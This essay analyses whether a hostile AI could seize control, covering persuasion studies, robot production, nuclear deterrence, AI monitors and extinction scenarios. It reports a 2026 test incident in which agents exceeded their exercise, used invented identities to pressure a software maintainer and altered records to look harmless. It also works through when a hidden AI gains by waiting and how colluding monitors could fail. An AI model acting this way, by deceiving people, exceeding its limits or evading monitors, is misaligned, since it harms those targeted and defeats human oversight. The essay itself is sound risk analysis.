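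These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the results almost equal. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. The chatbots also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial is reasonable evidence that the AI systems of that time didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about what an AI could do with experienced staff or robots.

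Projects of that kind have gone better. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The drug had the desired effect on cells in a dish, but only trials lasting months or years could show whether it helps patients.

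In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost fell by 40 per cent. Luuk's one-at-a-time model can't represent running about 6,000 tests per round, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round's results before designing the next. The companies demonstrated the improvement on a single protein, using a well-understood process, so the task was much easier than inventing a new kind of machine. Ginkgo also owned the robots, and its staff still handled the materials and knew what the experiments were for.

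## Acting on the physical world without a body

GPT-5 needed Ginkgo's staff and robots to carry out its experiments. A hostile AI would need similar help, or a way to do without it. It could pay or persuade people, take over computer-controlled equipment, build robots and factories, or wait for people to give it authority because they find it useful.

### Paying and persuading people

An AI that can do skilled work online can probably earn money and hire people, who may never learn that their employer is an AI. It would have to persuade people to do things they wouldn't do for pay.

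*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI persuasion, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

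The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did. No group of human persuaders matched them.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

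The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. During coaching, they could then practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's lead seems to come from how fast it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The experiments show that an AI can win arguments by volume, but provide little evidence that it understands people better than a good debater.

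In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group's, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An AI would have to keep talking to its supporters if it needed their lasting loyalty rather than a single favour.

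The participants were also paid to talk, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade someone who had good reason to refuse. This happened while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also funded the persuasion study, was testing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

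In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintain the project, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

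AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI can't tell how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when a security monitor detected unusual traffic and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

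One refusal is weak evidence that people will generally refuse. AISI thinks several of the attempts failed only narrowly, because somebody was alert. An agent can also ask many people. If it asks a hundred, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But if each also has a 2 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that somebody does is about 87 per cent too. Mass persuasion therefore suits an agent that needs one careless person and can act before anyone believes the reports. It suits a long secret project much less well, because the project needs many helpers and one report could end it.

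### Operating equipment that computers already run

Computers control power stations, water pumps, warehouses and production lines, so an agent that broke into them could move physical things without anyone's cooperation. The agent would need access to the right network and enough knowledge of the equipment to make it do something useful.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports how AI systems did on two simulated networks in tests published in May. One simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to overcome. The other includes an industrial control system and takes seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview overcame the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overcame the company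 network three times.

No model had completed the industrial network before. An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck in the office computers that lead to the industrial ones. AISI pointed out that the failure didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with a foothold inside. Real operators have security staff who may notice an intruder and lock it out. But the May results are out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is OpenAI's account of its own model, though a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges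 it to restrict its product.

An attacker who gets into an industrial system may still fail to do lasting damage. Stuxnet, the best-known attack on industrial equipment, was a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and hid the cause by showing technicians false readings. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

Existing equipment is also limited to what its builders designed it to do. An agent that controlled a power station could black out a city, but it couldn't use the station to mine copper or repair a turbine. Control of existing equipment is therefore much more useful for causing or threatening damage than for building anything. But people can often disconnect a machine and run it by hand, and an agent that cut the power might switch off its own servers.

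### Robots and how fast their numbers could grow

General-purpose robots would let an AI do manual work without human helpers, but there are few of them so far. Fortune (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000. TechNode also reports a forecast of 60,000 for the full year. If shipments reach that number, the total in existence probably passed 50,000 around the autumn.

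The two counts differ on how the robots are used. TechNode reports that more than 70 per cent are in industrial and commercial use. Counterpoint Research reports that more than 60 per cent are used for entertainment, research and producing training data, with 13 per cent in manufacturing and 5 per cent in warehouses and logistics. A robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as commercial in one survey and as entertainment in the other. On Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 of the new robots went to factories and warehouses. Factories also have more than four million older industrial robots, but most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed task.

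Two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three-quarters of the humanoids in TechNode's count. If they can update their robots remotely, an agent that broke into both companies could reach most of the new machines. For now, it would gain a small and rather clumsy workforce.

Whether the robot workforce stays small depends on how quickly production grows. A billion robots working day and night would put in as many hours as about four billion people on a 40-hour week, more than the world's workforce. Going from 50,000 robots to a billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or about 14.3 doublings. That would take about 14 years at one doubling a year, or under four years at one a quarter.

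Recent growth falls between these two rates. Shipments rose 3.7-fold in a year, which is nearly two doublings, and at that pace the number of robots would reach a billion in about seven and a half years. TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 robots a year in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months and a billion robots in nearly 19 years. But such forecasts have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley expected 14,000 humanoids to ship in China in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and in June to 50,000, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website (2026).

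Growing quickly is easier from a small base. At the quarterly pace, manufacturers would have three months to build the 500 million robots needed for the last doubling. If each robot weighs 60 kilograms, that is 30 million tonnes, roughly what the car industry produces in three months, so the weight of material is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The motors, gears, batteries and chips would be harder to supply, because robots need far more of some of these parts per kilogram than cars do.

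### The argument for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that production could speed up greatly if robots built the factories that make robots. At present, a country that wants more factory workers has to wait for children to grow up. Once robots can do the work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make robots, and those robots can build more factories. Manufacturers also learn as they produce, so each generation of robots should be cheaper and quicker to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

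How soon the world has a billion robots depends heavily on whether the growth rate doubles after every doubling in the number of robots or after every five. Suppose the number at first doubles once a year. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, the first five take five years, the next five take two and a half, and the last four or so take about one, for a total of about eight and a half years. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling, reaching a billion takes about two years, but the last doubling would take about an hour, which no factory could manage. The acceleration has to stop at some point, and past learning curves don't show where.

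Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tried to calculate the starting pace of growth from data on American industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the method, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other. If labour is no longer scarce, growth depends on how quickly the economy's machines and buildings can produce more machines and buildings.

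In the part of the series on power, Binder uses each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything the industry buys from other industries. An industry with a payback time of T years can grow by at most 1/T a year, so it takes at least T × ln 2 years to double. For example, if power stations had a payback time of 18 months (an invented figure), the electricity supply would take at least 12.5 months or so to double. Steelworks and robot factories need electricity, so they couldn't double faster than that for long.

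A later part of the series considers cheaper, short-lived equipment and older methods that use more labour, and arrives at a maximum pace of one doubling every four to eight months. Binder describes these changes as a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

Binder acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The tables show faster growth partly because they are based on the assumption that robots can already do all the work people do. They don't show how hard it is to build a robot that can, for example, maintain a blast furnace.

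Energy is the most serious physical objection, and Binder himself finds that it is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have collected the energy needed to make the copy. Another reader, commenting on Binder's first part, thinks four hours of battery storage would be far too little to make solar power reliable. The same discussion covers whether there is enough oil for an economy ten times as large. One answer is that factories can make oil from gas or coal, as some already do, but this industry would have to grow a lot.

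Metals raise a similar problem. Manufacturers could replace scarce copper with aluminium, but motors and transformers would be about 1.3 times as large for the same output. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an introduction to an interview with Binder, reports that he doesn't see scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. That may be true of the amount of metal in the ground, but a mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. A determined government could shorten exploration and permitting, which take up much of that time, but digging the shafts and building the roads would still take time.

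Supply chains could also be more fragile than the tables suggest, because the tables give averages for whole industries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. An economy could have plenty of machinery overall and still be held up by a shortage of these machines.

These objections make doublings every few weeks hard to believe with anything like today's technology, but they are weaker against a doubling every year or two. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought a roughly tenfold acceleration of economic growth was plausible, though they were not highly confident of it. Growth of 30 per cent a year doubles output every 2.6 years. If the number of robots grew only that fast, it would take almost 38 years to reach a billion.

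None of these calculations describes something an agent could do in secret. The growth rates depend on the whole economy taking part, including its mines, power stations and ports. Their owners would have to agree, and people would see the factories going up.

### Being given authority

Company owners might let an AI act for them because it is useful. People can give a machine both authority and trust, so Patel's view that power comes mainly from these doesn't rule out an AI takeover, though it is often used to argue against one. An AI given authority this way can order materials and hire contractors in the company's name without breaking into anything.

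People already delegate a good deal of work to AI. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. AI systems will probably take over thinking sooner than manual work, because software multiplies faster than machinery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that each unit of it does ten times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year. Robot shipments surged last year, but they grew less than fourfold. For some years, then, there may be many AI planners and managers for every robot, and people would carry out most of their plans.

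A company can delegate work to an AI and keep final authority over it. It can let an AI write all its software and still dismiss it, as long as somebody in the company understands the software well enough to take over. The owners can also set limits on spending or require a signature. How well these limits work depends on whether people keep them up to date. AISI's test agents had open internet access without having to trick anyone into giving it to them. AISI had granted it because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

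### Who keeps the power and chips running

An agent that killed or disabled everyone would lose the people who run the power grid, repair the cooling systems and make the chips. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay predicting that AI will defeat humanity with ordinary technology, acknowledges this dependence and calls automating the economy the hard part. Starting a pandemic or a nuclear war might be easier than automating the economy, but the agent might not survive long afterward.

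The agent wouldn't need to replace everything at once. Power stations that burn coal or gas need fuel deliveries within days or weeks, so it would need a working energy supply from the start. Chips last longer. If 10 per cent of them failed each year, the agent would have six and a half years to start making new ones before it lost half its computing power. A commenter on the essay points out that the agent could also ignore food, medicine and films, and automate only computers, transport, mining and weapons.

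Even this shorter list is long, because today's most advanced chips depend on thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries, and nobody knows how small a self-sufficient chip industry could be. The agent also couldn't count on Binder's yearly doubling, because his calculation starts with enough robots to staff the whole economy. An agent that struck in 2026 would have about 50,000 humanoids, and most of the world's factories would stand idle.

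The agent could keep people alive and make them work. Threats or bribes might be enough to keep power station crews working, and some people might never learn who they were working for. But every technician it relied on could sabotage it. An agent that didn't care about its own survival would not have this problem, since it would only have to cause destruction.

So an AI system with the goal of outlasting humanity has a strong reason to wait until robots can do the essential work. This gives people some protection for now, but the protection weakens with every job they automate.

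### Sudden seizure and gradual handover

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which an AI gets people to end its dependence on them. It starts as an adviser inside an AI company and secretly takes control of rival companies' systems. It then persuades one company to let it build helpful robots, which are profitable and popular. Within a few years, the great powers run their economies and armies on these robots, perhaps because the AI has provoked a war in which anyone who automates slowly is at a disadvantage. By the time it attacks, it no longer needs people, and it can show them false information about what is happening, as Stuxnet did.

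The secret parts of this plan carry most of the risk for the AI, because it has to control rival systems for years without any engineer finding out. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face incident, though the agents involved made little effort to hide.

Much of the story could happen without the secrecy. A commenter on the essay describes societies that automate food, energy and transport because people want to be fed, healthy and rich. In this scenario, regions that refuse to automate fall behind those that do. Armies that give AI control of their weapons beat armies that keep people in charge, until no human-run armies are left. Every decision is made in public, and the people who make it may have good reasons.

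If one country doubled its output every year, as Binder thinks possible, while a rival that started at the same size grew by 3 per cent a year, the first would produce about 28 times as much as the second after five years. Since physical output matters for military power, the rival would find it very hard to hold back, even if its citizens preferred slower growth. Competition on this scale hasn't started, and it depends on robots that can do nearly all human work.

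Gradual handover also requires much less intelligence than a sudden seizure. An army might put an AI in charge of its supplies because the AI does the job more cheaply than officers, even if it couldn't outwit the army. If people lost control this way, it would be weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could win a war from a rented server.

People can also stop handing over work at any point while they still know how to do it themselves. A government could require human crews at power stations and accept the extra cost, and voters who lost their jobs might demand it. Handing over work doesn't by itself unite the machines against people, because thousands of separate systems with different owners and instructions could keep competing with each other. Humanity would lose control altogether only if the systems acted together or people became unable to correct any of them.

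A society that had handed over its power stations, mines and factories would be far easier to seize. An agent that struck then would gain an economy that could run without people, so it would no longer have its strongest practical reason to wait.

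## What defenders have on their side

At the start of a conflict with a hostile AI, people would own the land, weapons and factories, and would supply the AI's electricity. The value of these advantages depends on whether people can use them before the AI finds a way to bypass them. Using some of them would also require many governments and companies to act together.

### Power, weapons, industry and territory

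The most direct defence is to cut the power to a hostile AI. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share alone drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Data centres on this scale are easy to find, and their operators can shut them down quickly. If the AI ran only there, shutting them down would probably end the conflict.

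Shutting down an AI is harder when several companies must each shut down the copies on their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Suppose copies of an AI had spread to ten providers, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of shutting them down in time. The chance that all ten would succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

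A shutdown also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on AI. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The more disruptive a shutdown would be, the more evidence officials are likely to want before ordering one.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if they decide to. Nobody has built one yet. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and think the current course will probably end in catastrophe, but they point out that people who doubt this might want the same system as a defence against terrorism.

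Defenders could use weapons to destroy a data centre that nobody will switch off. But many targets would be in the defenders' own countries, and bombing one in a rival nuclear state could start a war. The defenders would also have to know where to aim. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines AI systems setting up a headquarters on land that belongs to human allies, perhaps underground. Governments might notice that something was wrong without knowing how serious it was. If the AI systems then acquired dangerous weapons, governments might hesitate to attack, as they already do with some fairly small countries.

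Industry matters most in a long conflict, because factories take months or years to change what they make. It protects people even if they don't agree on anything, since the AI would at first need the same factories and workers to keep its hardware running.

Territory also helps defenders even when they make no collective decision. People live almost everywhere, so an attacker who wanted to kill them all would have to reach a great many places. Owning land helps much less in finding out what a computer on it is doing.

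### Lanchester's laws

People would also start with a large advantage in numbers. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what such an advantage is worth in battle during the First World War. Suppose one side has A fighters who each disable opponents at a rate a, and the other has B fighters who each do so at a rate b. If everyone can shoot at everyone, each side's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting at it:

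dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is the quality of its fighters times the square of their number. If the two sides have A and B fighters of quality a and b, then aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB². A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs fighters a hundred times as good to match its opponent.

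A larger side benefits twice from its numbers because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more people. If 1,000 fighters meet 600 of equal quality, √(1,000² − 600²) = 800 of the larger side are left when the last of the 600 falls.

Lanchester's linear law describes battles in which fighters meet one at a time, as in a narrow pass, or fire into an area without aiming. In these battles aA − bB stays constant, so fighters who are ten times as good can make up for being outnumbered ten to one. The 1,000 in the example finish with 400.

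Under the square law, the smaller side does much better if it can fight its enemies separately. A hundred fighters who meet 1,000 at once have to be 100 times as good. If they meet ten groups of 100, one after another, they have to be only ten times as good, because 10 × 100² is 100,000, while 1,000² is 1,000,000. Humanity's numbers would help it far less if governments fought separately, or if some sided with the AI against their rivals, as several peoples in Mexico sided with Cortés.

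Both laws assume an open battle in which each side wears the other down. They leave out sabotage and surprise, which most takeover scenarios rely on. An attacker who disables an army's communications may defeat it without disabling many soldiers. Quality in these laws means only the rate at which a fighter disables opponents. A system that is a hundred times as good as people at mathematics might be much less than a hundred times as good at disabling opponents, so we can't use the laws to work out how intelligent an AI would have to be to win.

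### How many copies could run

People might not stay in the majority if Karnofsky is right that several hundred million copies of an AI could run for a year each. His estimate assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The training computers could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He placed this around 2036.

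Estimates of how many human workers today's AI hardware could match depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models produced each day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed far more tokens than that to do a day's worth of software tasks, and counting by tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives about 100,000.

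The number of AI agents that could run at once is rising quickly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate this number for new AI hardware from projected shipments of the memory chips that limit its production. The memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones, though delays in building data centres could postpone this. The upper figure for the most capable models is about 3.4 per cent of the world's five billion working-age people. Karnofsky estimated 5 to 10 per cent, so the hardware could come close to his figure almost a decade earlier than he assumed.

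If the number then grew as fast as it has recently, it would reach five billion about two to three years later. Li measures the world's capacity for running agents in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A shortage of memory or electricity could slow this growth.

These agents can't yet replace people in most jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Karnofsky's argument requires systems that can do nearly everything a person can do remotely, and for now the software is further from what the argument requires than the hardware is.

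Karnofsky also counts all the AI systems as one side, but in practice several companies' models would share the hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If that share applied to the 171 million agents, the three companies' models would account for 34 to 51 million of them. A hostile model from one company would have fewer still, unless it took over hardware or the other models joined it.

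Copying an AI doesn't give it more robots to act through either. In an open battle of the kind Lanchester described, tens of millions of agents with only about 50,000 humanoid robots would hardly count as a force. The agents would matter much more in computer security, where Karnofsky thinks AI systems could greatly outnumber the human defenders. The world has several million security specialists, so 50 million capable agents would outnumber them by around ten to one.

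Speed would add to this advantage in digital work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would provide as many hours of thought as 50 million people working without a break. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects AI systems to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but notes that they may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

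### Early discovery and hiding

The chess blogger titotal thinks humanity could have an overwhelming lead in resources if it discovered a hostile AI early. The usual reply is that a capable AI would behave well until it could win. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which most people avoid doomed attacks on the government but join quickly once they see a real chance of success.

The two sides make different assumptions about the weaker AI systems that come first. Early discovery is much more likely if some of those systems attack too soon, fail publicly and lead people to tighten their defences. Karnofsky expects scattered failures of this kind but assumes people will keep using AI anyway.

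Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic about how people would respond. In their fictional scenario, a system called Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI when it starts a plague. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls these assumptions unrealistic even today. He expects job losses, scams and other visible disruption to alarm people before a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks, a claim that Kraus thinks would take a whole book to assess.

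So far, AI systems have been bad at hiding. Besides the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI, agents in an outside company's safety test probed Epoch AI's website in October 2026 and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI reports that the agents got no private data. Meanwhile, companies have kept adding capacity to run agents, as Karnofsky would expect. These incidents are weak evidence about a deliberate takeover, because the agents were mostly trying to complete tests. They also leave out any system that nobody has caught.

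Waiting has risks for the AI as well. Its developers might discover it, replace it with a newer model or retrain it. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 40 per cent chance if it waits two years. If people have a 3 per cent chance of discovering it each month, it stays hidden for two years with probability 0.97²⁴, or about 48 per cent, so waiting gives it a 19 per cent chance of winning. If the monthly chance of discovery is 6 per cent, waiting gives it about a 9 per cent chance, slightly worse than attacking at once.

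Better monitoring can help even if it never catches the AI, because it can leave the AI with no better option than to attack early, when its attack would be weaker. But this works only if the AI knows about the monitoring and judges its own chances correctly. An overconfident AI might attack too early with or without monitoring. One that overestimated its opponents might wait longer than it needed to, which would give people more time to find it.

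### People helped by AI tools

Barak and Edelman argue that a hostile AI would have to defeat people who were using powerful AI themselves. They distinguish systems with long-term goals, such as taking over the world, from systems that do limited jobs whose results people can check, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. In their view, a takeover could succeed only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than limited ones in several important fields. Otherwise people could keep up by using the limited ones.

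Some researchers doubt that an all-AI firm would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They also suggest that people could extract useful parts from a system with long-term goals and leave the goals behind. There are ways to identify such parts in neural networks, but nobody has shown that this would work on a dangerous system.

Barak and Edelman give a reason for doubt in a footnote to their own essay. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer helps. A human chief executive might likewise become unnecessary if AI became much better at strategy, which they think is unlikely.

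Another difficulty is that many jobs mix short and long horizons. A commenter on the essay cites the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who set out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually used it to complete the proof. If AI tools have to plan research over several years to be useful, they will be harder to keep free of long-term goals.

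The tools might also be unreliable, but the models that failed Epoch AI's employee test could still be useful for checking logs or finding software flaws, since a defender can discard many bad answers to get one good one. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, and they hope AI will help people write much more provably secure software. Easy checking is most useful when people can state exactly what they want, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to meet a precise specification, and less useful for judging whether a new laboratory has a hidden purpose.

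The more serious objection is that defenders' AI tools might side with the attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares think people wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them loyal. Kraus replies that even imperfect control could prevent widespread collusion. He suggests using cheap, fast models to check a more capable system's outputs, emails and memory for signs of a plot.

Whether AI monitors would expose a plot by other AIs depends heavily on how independent the monitors are. Suppose each of ten monitors has an 80 per cent chance of joining the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one stays loyal is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If they are copies of the same model and all decide alike, the chance is only 20 per cent. Defenders would do better with monitors from different developers, or with older and simpler ones. A loyal monitor still has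 to recognise the plot, and somebody has to act on its warning.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the most powerful weapons people have. Nuclear-armed states deter one another because each could retaliate even after a surprise attack. In 2025, security writers disagreed about whether AI could end this deterrence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of military lead. A state with the weaker kind could subdue rivals with drones or cyberattacks, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with the stronger kind could also prevent retaliation. AI might help it find submarines and mobile missile launchers, confuse the enemy about what was happening, or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike.

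Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that August, doubted that AI would remove the threat of retaliation. Submarines are hard to find in a vast and opaque ocean, and a state that fears for its launchers can move them more often or build decoys. An attacker would also need to be almost certain of success. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 missiles, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and on average three would survive.

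This calculation assumes that the attacker destroys each missile separately. A single flaw in the system that sends launch orders could disable all 300. States know this and keep backup systems, so the attacker would have to defeat those too, without a realistic rehearsal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore seem right about the kind of lead states have had before. Their argument is weaker against a superintelligence, because nobody can list everything it might discover.

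Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before any state gets that far. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect others to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. Barnett and Scher object that this is stable only if states can see what their rivals are building and can sabotage it. States can probably do both while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but might not be able to if it came to need far fewer.

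The debate is mainly about states, which have cities and leaders to lose. A rogue AI without territory would be much harder to deter. Its servers might be in the defenders' own cities, and copies elsewhere could survive an attack. If an AI controlled a state, or had persuaded one to protect it, that state's nuclear weapons could deter attacks on the AI.

### Defeat, loss of control and extinction

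How well these advantages protect people depends on what the AI has to achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any realistic way to influence civilisation's long-term course. Disempowered people could still be alive and even prosperous, and might have given up their power without a fight. To defeat humanity in a war, an AI would have to overcome whatever governments and armies resisted it, but to cause extinction it would have to reach everyone, including people in remote places who had taken no part in the war.

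In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. RAND concluded that this was possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Pandemics were a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change, which seemed unlikely to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war worried him more than AI.

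Killing everyone is so hard because even a tiny fraction of the world's population is a large number of people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive. They would be scattered, and many might die later from hunger or lack of medicine, but people have survived in small groups before. The RAND study also concluded that an AI would probably need to take further action against the survivors, so it would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

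Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Governments have carried out genocides with simple technology once they controlled a population, and an AI that had permanently defeated humanity could take as long as it liked. This is a strong reply to anyone who takes the RAND study as evidence that people would keep control. But it assumes the AI has already won, so it gives no reason to expect that an AI would win.

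The study is therefore most reassuring about plans that begin with mass killing. An AI that released a disease before it had control would warn the survivors and lose many of the people who kept its hardware running. It could avoid both problems by taking control first, but it would have to do that while people still had their weapons, factories and power switches.
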